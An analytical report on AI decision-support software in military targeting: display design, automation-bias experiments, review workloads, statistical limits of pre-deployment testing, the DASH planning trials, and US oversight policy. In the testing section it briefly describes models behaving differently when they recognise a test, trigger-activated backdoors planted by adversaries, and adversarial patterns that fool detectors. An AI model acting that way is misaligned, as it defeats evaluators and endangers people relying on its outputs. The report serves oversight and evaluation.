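A commander can ask a staff officer how sure she is and who told her, and a good staff officer will mention a doubt before anyone asks. Software provides information about uncertainty and sources only if its designers have planned for it.

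Human summaries were slow, which also limited how many attacks an army could prepare. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, officers cross-checked at length each person they wanted to kill at home, which was possible because the list held only a few dozen senior commanders. The ICRC study quotes a former Israeli official who said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the Gospel produced 100 a day. An error rate that was tolerable on a list of thirty names produces thousands of mistakes on a list of tens of thousands. Ben Daniel's highly critical article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that even a more precise system can lead to more deaths if it makes many more attacks possible.

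The best argument for software is that it can summarize information without discarding the original. A spoken briefing leaves no record, but a program can easily store a link from every mark on the map to the image behind it. If the officer cannot see the haze or the second label, it is usually because nobody designed the screen to show them.

### Displays that keep the detail

A more informative screen could still show the lorry as a single mark. When the officer selected the mark, a card like this might open:

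```
MISSILE LAUNCHER?  0.71     next: flatbed lorry  0.24
Label from      satellite image, 09:40, haze          [open]
Position from   drone video, 11:32                    [open]
Track           2 gaps (95 min, 3 min), same vehicle not confirmed
Reports         2 reports, 1 original source          [open]
Objection       analyst, 10:20: "load could be pipes" [open]
```

Each line of the card gives information that the system dropped while assembling the target package, and the card takes perhaps fifteen seconds to read.

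The links let the officer drill down from a summary to the data behind it. They should open the original image rather than a description of it. Palantir advertises a related feature in MetaConstellation, a platform that combines data from many sensors. According to Wood and colleagues, the company says users can ask questions in plain language to clarify the system's outputs. This could save time, but the answer is another summary, and a fluent one may leave out the same haze.

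The card gives two times because the label is older than the position. A single "last updated" field would show 11:32 and make the old label look recent. For buildings the gap can be years, as with the outdated intelligence that officials appear to have used in the Minab strike. The most useful date is often the date of the oldest fact the recommendation depends on. A map could also fade marks as their data ages, so that an officer notices old ones without opening anything.

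To show disagreement, the system has to keep the second label and the analyst's objection attached to the target at every step. It could also run two different classifiers and highlight the objects they label differently. If both were trained on the same images, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. The ranked list that Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine, with confidence levels, sources and damage estimates, would be much better than a bare mark, but it would still need a separate field for objections like the analyst's.

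Counting original sources is harder because intelligence agencies conceal their informers' identities, sometimes even from allies, so two agencies may use the same informer without realising it. They could give each source a code that stays the same in every report and does not reveal a name. Software could then recognise repeated codes, but only if the agencies agreed on a common scheme, and some would refuse. Where the origin is unknown, the card should show this, and the ranking software should not treat the reports as independent.

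For a list of people such as Lavender's, a card could show each person's rating, the current threshold, and the date of the last accuracy check, with the definition the checkers used. It could also list the few records that raised the rating most. An officer who saw that a man's rating came mainly from a second-hand phone could then question that specific evidence. But section 4's doubts about explanations also apply here, because the card would mislead the officer if those records had not determined the rating.

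An officer with 40 targets to review cannot read every image and report, and she may learn to ignore warnings if the screen is crowded with them. Designers can reserve the most prominent warnings for facts that could reverse the decision, such as an analyst's objection or a label much older than the position. Some officers will lack the security clearance to open a linked source, so the card should show that the source exists and name someone who can check it.

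The ICRC recommends that users have enough time to deliberate and a way to check an output against another source of information. For the lorry, an independent check would be a new picture taken from a lower angle before anyone approved the strike. The card could include this suggestion, but a commander would have to make a drone available and risk the lorry leaving in the meantime. An officer with 20 seconds per target could read the card but not open its links. Only experiments can show whether officers with more time would open them.

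## Do operators catch the system's errors, and do explanations help?

Armed forces often answer concerns about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every target. That person is a safeguard only if they reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. This can seldom be measured in war, because an army that bombs the wrong building may never find out. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, though the combat record of an older air-defence system shows what can go wrong.

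### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In its automatic mode, the Patriot fires at whatever its software identifies as a threat unless an operator overrides it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying both jets as enemy missiles. Two British airmen and an American died, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports. Patriot batteries launched 11 times in the campaign, according to Breaking Defense, so friendly aircraft accounted for 18 percent of the engagements.

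The battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode. It had just arrived, lacked full communications and had about sixty seconds to decide, according to a commentator's blog post (flyingpenguin, *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*). The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had lost power without the aircraft's crew knowing. The operators may have trusted the software too much, but they had little information that could have shown it was wrong.

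The Army then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Breaking Defense notes that the Navy jet was shot down after that.

A team from the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reviewing the two cases and watching Patriot crews train. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* recounts that the general who wanted the review was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team also criticised how the developers had automated the system. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on development, arguing that the Army could not have prevented the computer malfunction by improving its culture, because the malfunction came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

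*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the automated air-defence system on its warships. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into daily work or reduce it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) points out that established Army practice favoured Patriot's automated settings. The comparison is only suggestive, since ships and land batteries work in different conditions and there have been few accidents. The Navy's approach also did not prevent an accident in 1988, when an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

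### What wrong advice does to people's answers

In a typical experiment on automation bias, participants make a judgement, receive advice that is sometimes wrong, and may then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random.

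Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the strongest background 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. During practice, participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

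In a newer experiment with future officers, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) analyzed responses to right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to expose bad advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

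These rates include rounds in which people had already chosen the wrong answer and the software agreed with them, so the rates would be higher among people who started with the right answer. If participants were as accurate as they had been in practice (77 percent for cadets, 52 percent for civilians), wrong advice changed about 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the civilians'.

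*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger effect. Participants were first warned that mistakes could kill children. They then saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

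The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent before hearing the robot to 54 percent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since participants reversed 65 percent of their disputed answers even when the machine gave its opinion in a text box.

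By contrast, labels like those of object-detection software made no statistically significant difference to the decisions of military trainees in Australia, whether the labels were right or wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some of the films carried labels. With only 81 cadets, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong.

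The studies differed in both their participants' training and their tasks, so no single cause explains the gap between the results. Still, the opportunity to check probably matters a great deal. The Australian cadets could look at the person's hands, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol, and those who felt less sure of it were more likely to defer to the system. An officer who receives a label and a score without the image is more like Holbrook's participants.

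### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 45 percent. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

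That conclusion looks unreliable. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when the participant switched to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the software agreed would count as not following the advice. The 516 rounds they report for the cadets appear to include such cases, because 236 people would have had about that many easier rounds with AI advice in total. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in one's own judgement.

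The largest experiment with serving personnel gives better evidence of aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

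These participants did not defer to software more than to a human analyst. But the experiment compared how often they approved recommendations, not how often they were right to, so it does not show that they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. People who trust a human analyst too much and software slightly less would produce the same pattern. It is also not necessarily a mistake to be more reluctant to kill civilians when software recommends it.

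Ignoring good advice can still get people killed. In one set of films, the Australian cadets made many more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A wrong decision about the man with the camera meant shooting him, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew of the Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down. Ding counts the shootdown among accidents in which software development choices played a central part. Both accounts can be right, since a crew under stress is more likely to overlook correct information if the software presents it badly.

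Surveys of serving officers mostly measure attitudes, and an officer who expresses doubts in a questionnaire may still approve a wrong target when tired. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, found that American service members were sceptical about working with AI in a hypothetical war with a major power, and that their trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and oversight.

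### Better decisions, or only more approvals?

An explanation improves decisions if it helps people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. If it merely makes recommendations more persuasive, it can do harm. Suppose that officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
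| Explanation that reassures | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 71 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 75 |

Both explanations raise the approval rate from 60 to 75 percent, so a researcher who counted only approvals could not distinguish them, even though the first adds three mistaken strikes and the second prevents eight.

*Black Box Warfare* also tested explanations. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human analysts. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post that reprints the abstract, describes the added detail as three pieces of source data. The abstract concludes that explanations made people less averse to the software and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". The first of these findings is about acceptance. To show that decisions improved, an experiment would also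 need to include recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong and count how many participants approved them with and without the explanation.

Source data is also one of the more useful kinds of explanation, because an officer can compare it with the recommendation. A language model's fluent justification may give the officer nothing to compare. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. If a model's stated reasons do not match what produced its answer, as section 4 described, studying them carefully may only make an officer more confident in a mistake.

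Experiments with language-model advisers and military staff have so far focused on the models. Military Strategy Magazine describes trials by the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, in which models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. These are serious weaknesses in a planning tool, but testing the model alone cannot show whether a tired officer would notice the resulting errors in a well-written plan.

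Information about an adviser's reliability can help people who pay attention to it. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the adviser described as well tested, whereas comparable civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was reasonable, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false claim of extensive testing would have influenced them in the same way. A confidence score could likewise mislead operators if engineers have not checked it against results from the place where the army uses the system.

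Another option is to make people think before they see the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced excessive trust in software that helped people plan healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that, for decisions about lethal force, the software could withhold its advice during a period of deliberation or give it only when someone asks.

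In their own experiments, every participant committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, yet most still gave way when it disagreed. No group received the robot's opinion first, so the experiments can't show whether committing to an answer helped, but it clearly was not enough when participants had no further evidence to consult. In a headquarters, an officer could examine the image and write down what it shows before seeing the software's label. If the two disagreed, the officer would have a reason to reopen the image instead of just choosing which answer to believe.

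### One target every 86 seconds

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, which is one every 86 seconds. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that no human staff could check targets fast enough to support 1,000 strikes a day. The arithmetic does not support so general a claim, because many teams can work at once. The number of teams needed at any moment is:

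teams = targets per day × minutes per target ÷ 1,440

If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day requires 14 teams working around the clock, or 28 teams on 12-hour shifts, which a large military could provide. One of Lavender's users reported a review time of 20 seconds per target, though Kahn and colleagues think that figure was probably wrong. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 1,000 in less than six hours. An army could therefore attack 1,000 targets a day with careful checking or with almost none.

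Analysts may also have examined some targets long before the attack. In the first days of a war, an air force can strike buildings that have been on its lists for months, so the interval between strikes may be unrelated to how long analysts spent reviewing each target. But an early review can be out of date by the time of the strike, because a building's use can change.

The average can also hide a bottleneck. If 14 teams each spend 20 minutes on a target but one commander must approve every target, the commander has at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. The commander might reasonably rely on the teams, but would then add little checking. To judge a headquarters, an auditor needs to know how many people worked at each stage and how long they spent, particularly on targets that appeared at short notice.

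Staff cuts therefore matter as much as the number of strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people working in two 12-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets in a day, they could spend at most about 14 person-minutes on each target. With 2,000 people, they could spend 24 person-hours. Much of the saved labour was probably routine searching and copying, but some of those 2,000 people may have noticed errors while doing it.

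Commanders' demand for more targets can use up any time that software saves. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that about two weeks into any conflict, commanders run out of targets on their lists and ask how fast staff can generate more. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected the people using it.

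Shereshevsky considers the number of attacks that software makes possible a more profound risk than automation bias. The law of war permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to attack every one, and armies have often lacked the capacity to do so. Software can remove that limit even if officers check every target properly. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that use such software, or restricting those strikes to high-value targets. Shereshevsky presents his argument about the number of attacks as theoretical, and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software.

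### From the laboratory to a headquarters

War differs from these experiments in ways that could make checking either better or worse. Targeting staff have more than seven seconds, and they may have live video, colleagues and a lawyer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. None of the cadets in the American and Australian studies had served as an officer, and those at West Point had volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a little course credit.

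Another important difference is that the adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, while a useful targeting system would be right far more often. That higher accuracy probably makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, an officer who reviews 36 targets in a shift would see about two wrong recommendations, and might never learn that they were wrong. After a month of advice that seemed perfect, she could be much less vigilant than a cadet after ten rounds.

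The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that gave patients overdoses of treatment. It often stopped with obscure error messages, and operators could press "P" to proceed. Because the messages rarely indicated a real fault, some operators pressed the key dozens or even hundreds of times a day, including when the fault was real. A targeting cell is a very different setting, but if a system's recommendations almost always deserve approval, its operators could also start approving them by habit, even when they are wrong.

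Pressure is likely to make operators worse at catching errors. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites earlier research showing that automation bias increases under the kinds of stress common in war. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, switching was about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause. Emotion may matter too. The comment on Schneier on Security reports that participants in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An experiment can measure vengefulness but not reproduce what a soldier feels after losing friends.

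Laboratory studies also tend to test one person with one recommendation. In a headquarters, commanders set priorities and staff follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if those procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the results will be bad even if no individual is biased. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes another institutional problem, in which software removes options before the commander knows there was a choice. Experiments in which participants judge a single aircraft or film cannot show how often this happens.

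The experiments therefore cannot provide an error rate for Maven or any other system in use. They do show that people's willingness to challenge software varies greatly with the task, their training and what they can see, so armies and critics cannot assume either that officers will catch errors or that they will approve everything.

### Training

The West Point results are the best evidence for training among these studies, but they do not establish that training caused the cadets' advantage, because people were not randomly assigned to attend the academy. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians. Their advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which makes training a plausible explanation. Other differences, such as motivation, could also have contributed.

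Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a very short course could backfire. If people with some knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with none, an hour of demonstrations in which the software performs well might increase officers' trust without teaching them where it fails. A trial could assign officers to no course, a general introduction, or practice on cases that include known errors, and count how many new errors each group catches. It should retest them some months later, since the effect may fade.

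Training also needs to leave people able to exercise judgement at the end of a shift. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource that armies should conserve for decisions that need it. They ran no experiment, but their argument suggests that training and workload should be considered together. An officer trained to examine evidence carefully cannot use that skill if the queue allows no time for it.

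### Second reviewers, workload limits and planted errors

Requiring a second person to approve each target helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 20 percent of wrong recommendations, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4 percent. But if they see the same label and the same misleading picture, they may miss the same ones, and the second review could add nothing. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* notes that Maven already sends targets through the chain of command for approval. When several people approve the same target package, they are not checking the evidence independently.

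The second reviewer should also work from the original images and reports, without seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's decision. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets switched their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI. A junior officer who sees that a colonel has already approved a target may find it even harder to disagree. This kind of independent review would take more time, so an army might reserve it for strikes likely to endanger civilians and for a random sample of the rest. None of the experiments described above tested whether it helps.

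Workload limits would protect the time officers need to check targets. If each review had to take at least 20 minutes, an officer could complete at most 36 in a 12-hour shift without breaks. But officers could obey that rule by leaving a file open while they did something else, so a limit on the number of targets per person may be more useful. These experiments do not show where the limit should be. Researchers could test this by giving officers different workloads and finding the point at which they begin to miss more errors. The limit would be most useful when commanders are under pressure for more targets, but they would also have a strong incentive to suspend it then.

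An army could also test reviewers by planting errors. Airport security services already test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. In a targeting system, a supervisor would occasionally add a false recommendation, such as a known repair garage labelled as a missile depot, and record whether the reviewer rejected it. The system would have to block every planted target from reaching a weapon, even if all the reviewers approved it.

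Planted errors might improve vigilance as well as measure it, because officers would know that some recommendations were wrong. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation gives this idea some support, but it is not direct evidence that the method works in targeting. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because officers who could easily recognise them would pass the test and still miss real mistakes.

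The measurement would also need enough cases. If officers approved 10 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percent. A headquarters that reviewed hundreds of targets a day could collect 50 cases within weeks. An auditor could then compare the miss rate on quiet and busy days, or before and after the software began to show explanations.

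## What can testing before use establish?

Planted errors measure how well officers check the software. An army can also test the software itself before anyone relies on it, by giving it cases whose answers the testers know and counting its mistakes. Testing exposes a bad system quickly. If a detector mislabels 30 out of 100 lorries, the army can reject it the same afternoon. Showing that a system is good enough takes much longer, because the test has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes.

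### Three divided by the number of trials

A detector that labels all 100 vehicles in a test correctly may have been lucky. One that mislabels one vehicle in 100 on average still has about a 37 percent chance of labeling all 100 correctly.

More generally, if a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

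(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this rate a 95 percent upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
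|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even one failure increases the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 4,750 trials in total if they see one failure and about 6,300 if they see two.

One error in 1,000 nominations is not an especially strict standard for targeting. If software had nominated all 13,000 targets that Maven helped to strike in Iran, and had made errors at that rate, officers would have had to catch 13 mistakes.

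The trials also have to be independent. If testers take 3,000 frames from 30 videos, each showing one vehicle, the detector will tend to get all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

An army that wants to know a system's failure rate in particular conditions needs enough trials in each combination of those conditions. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and day or night make 24 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, the army needs 72,000 images whose contents someone has checked.

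Simulation can supply trials more cheaply than live testing. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible. It recommends simulations that testers continually check against physical tests. Without such checks, even a million simulated trials may show only that the software works in the simulator.

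### Snow, unfamiliar places and an enemy who adapts

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those of the test. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and around 30 percent in snow. The figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is now, but they illustrate how an average can mislead. Suppose a detector is right 63 percent of the time without snow and 30 percent with it. It will score about 60 percent on a test set in which one image in ten shows snow and about 47 percent if half of them do, and both scores overstate its accuracy in snow.

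The comparison with soldiers was easier to establish. A gap of 24 percentage points would show up clearly if soldiers and software each looked at about a hundred representative images. Tests are therefore good at finding large differences between two ways of doing a job, but much worse at proving that disasters will stay rare.

Moving a system to a new place can cause as much trouble as a change in weather. ARI recounts that Maven's image recognition was initially trained on Middle Eastern data, mainly from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US military tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements and found that the software would not be useful there. Its developers then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. No amount of further testing on Afghan images could have revealed the problem.

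In war, an enemy deliberately looks for ways to make a system fail. ARI describes experiments in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system confidently read it as a speed limit sign. A detector might pass 3,000 trials because only one paint pattern in several thousand confuses it. If an enemy discovers that pattern, he can paint it on all his launchers, and the detector will then fail nearly every time. The trials correctly measured the detector's performance, but only on vehicles whose owners had not yet tried to fool it.

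If an enemy has corrupted the training data and the testers draw their images from the same source, the model may pass because the test contains the same false labels. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in use.

### New versions, and parts that fail together

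A test run without failures is evidence about the version that the testers used. An army that updated its detector every week and wanted the same assurance each time would need 156,000 trials a year. The army can automatically rerun old cases on each new version, which takes little effort and catches many accidental changes. But developers can tune the software to cases they know, so the army also needs a supply of new ones.

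Small changes to an algorithm can have large effects. In one of the Air Force experiments described below, the Pentagon reported that a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. A careless adjustment might do as much damage.

Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in combination. Suppose a ranking program ignores detections that score below 0.70, a threshold engineers chose for an old detector. A new detector identifies vehicles more accurately but gives higher scores, so a doubtful lorry that used to score 0.65 now scores 0.75. The new detector passes its test because more of its labels are right, and the ranking program passes because its code hasn't changed. But together they send the officer more doubtful lorries than before.

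The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 happened in a similar way. ARI explains that after the first one, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. The officer in charge then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in a mode where ready launchers engaged automatically, and it shot down the US Navy jet. The standby rule and the automatic mode each worked as designed. Only a test of the whole battery, with a crew giving orders under pressure, would have been likely to expose the problem.

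### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on software that writes battle plans, in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and Air Force programmers built tools that proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons should attack a set of targets. The Air Force compared these proposals with plans written by military staff.

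The Air Force said software made planning seven times as fast in the first experiment without adding mistakes. In the second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. However, Major General Robert Claude said not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle. For example, some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons without taking proper account of the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

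The Department of War said that in the same experiment the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because staff under time pressure also write plans that would fail. An officer may still find it harder to catch a subtle error in a plan she did not write.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but these covered only roughly 20 problems, with about 300 solutions for each. If a program overlooked cloud cover in one problem, hundreds of its solutions could contain the same mistake. For estimating how often the software would fail on a new problem, the sample size was therefore closer to 20 than to 6,000. Even with no failures on 20 problems, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

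Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that in the third experiment 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people wrote. People took about 19 minutes and the software took less than one. The participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the problems included protecting a disabled ship and moving aircraft from a damaged base.

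Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces as well. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they normally used. The 48 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how staff perform in their own headquarters.

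Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company with the best tool had helped its software by cleaning up the spreadsheets and rewriting the text so that the program could read them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several tools also tends to overstate how good that tool is. Seven teams took part. Suppose their seven tools were equally good, with 90 percent of their plans valid in the long run, and each wrote 30 plans. The highest score would then average about 97 percent by luck alone. The actual winner may well have been better than the others, but the Air Force would need to test it again on new problems to find out.

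The experiment also left out much of what makes planning difficult. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused errors in the second experiment, so people added some of its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, inventions that language models sometimes present as fact. If the team had thoroughly checked 100 plans, up to 3 percent of plans could still contain a hallucination under the 3/n rule.

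The Air Force's programme distinguishes 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out, and writing courses of action is one of them. Even if each step were done correctly 97 percent of the time, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors, assuming the errors were independent. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The experiments show that software can produce plausible plans very quickly and that, on unfamiliar problems, some tools make far fewer errors than people under stress. But the experiments were too small and artificial to show how often the tools would make errors in war.

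### Directive 3000.09 covers the weapon

Tests matter only if someone requires them and acts on the results. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive requires rigorous procedures to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be stopped. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets a person has selected.

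The directive does not cover decision-support systems because it classifies weapons by what happens after activation. If an officer picks a lorry from a ranked list and launches a guided missile at it, the directive covers whether the missile hits that lorry but not why the lorry was on the list. A targeting aid built into a weapon can come under the directive, while very similar software on a headquarters server does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the presumption that decision-support systems preserve human judgement. They want the directive to require careful human review of every software-generated target and a named person accountable for each engagement.

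A weapon's formal category may not describe what it can do, either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they can run autonomously. Testers who examined only the permitted mode would have no evidence about the autonomous mode.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, and the last confirmed revision was in January 2023. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A new version could also close the gap for decision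 support, but only if its drafters extended it beyond weapons.

### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons that the military had not tested properly, such as the M-16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. It oversees operational testing, in which real users try a system in conditions close to actual use. This kind of test is the most likely to show how software, officers and procedures work together.

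In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and said that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to its figures, the testing office's civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 in January 2026. The testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The four teams that cover air, naval, land and space warfare went from 62 civilian posts to 17, so even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per post rose from about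 four to about ten. By January they had 28 posts, which lowered the ratio to about six. These ratios leave out military staff.

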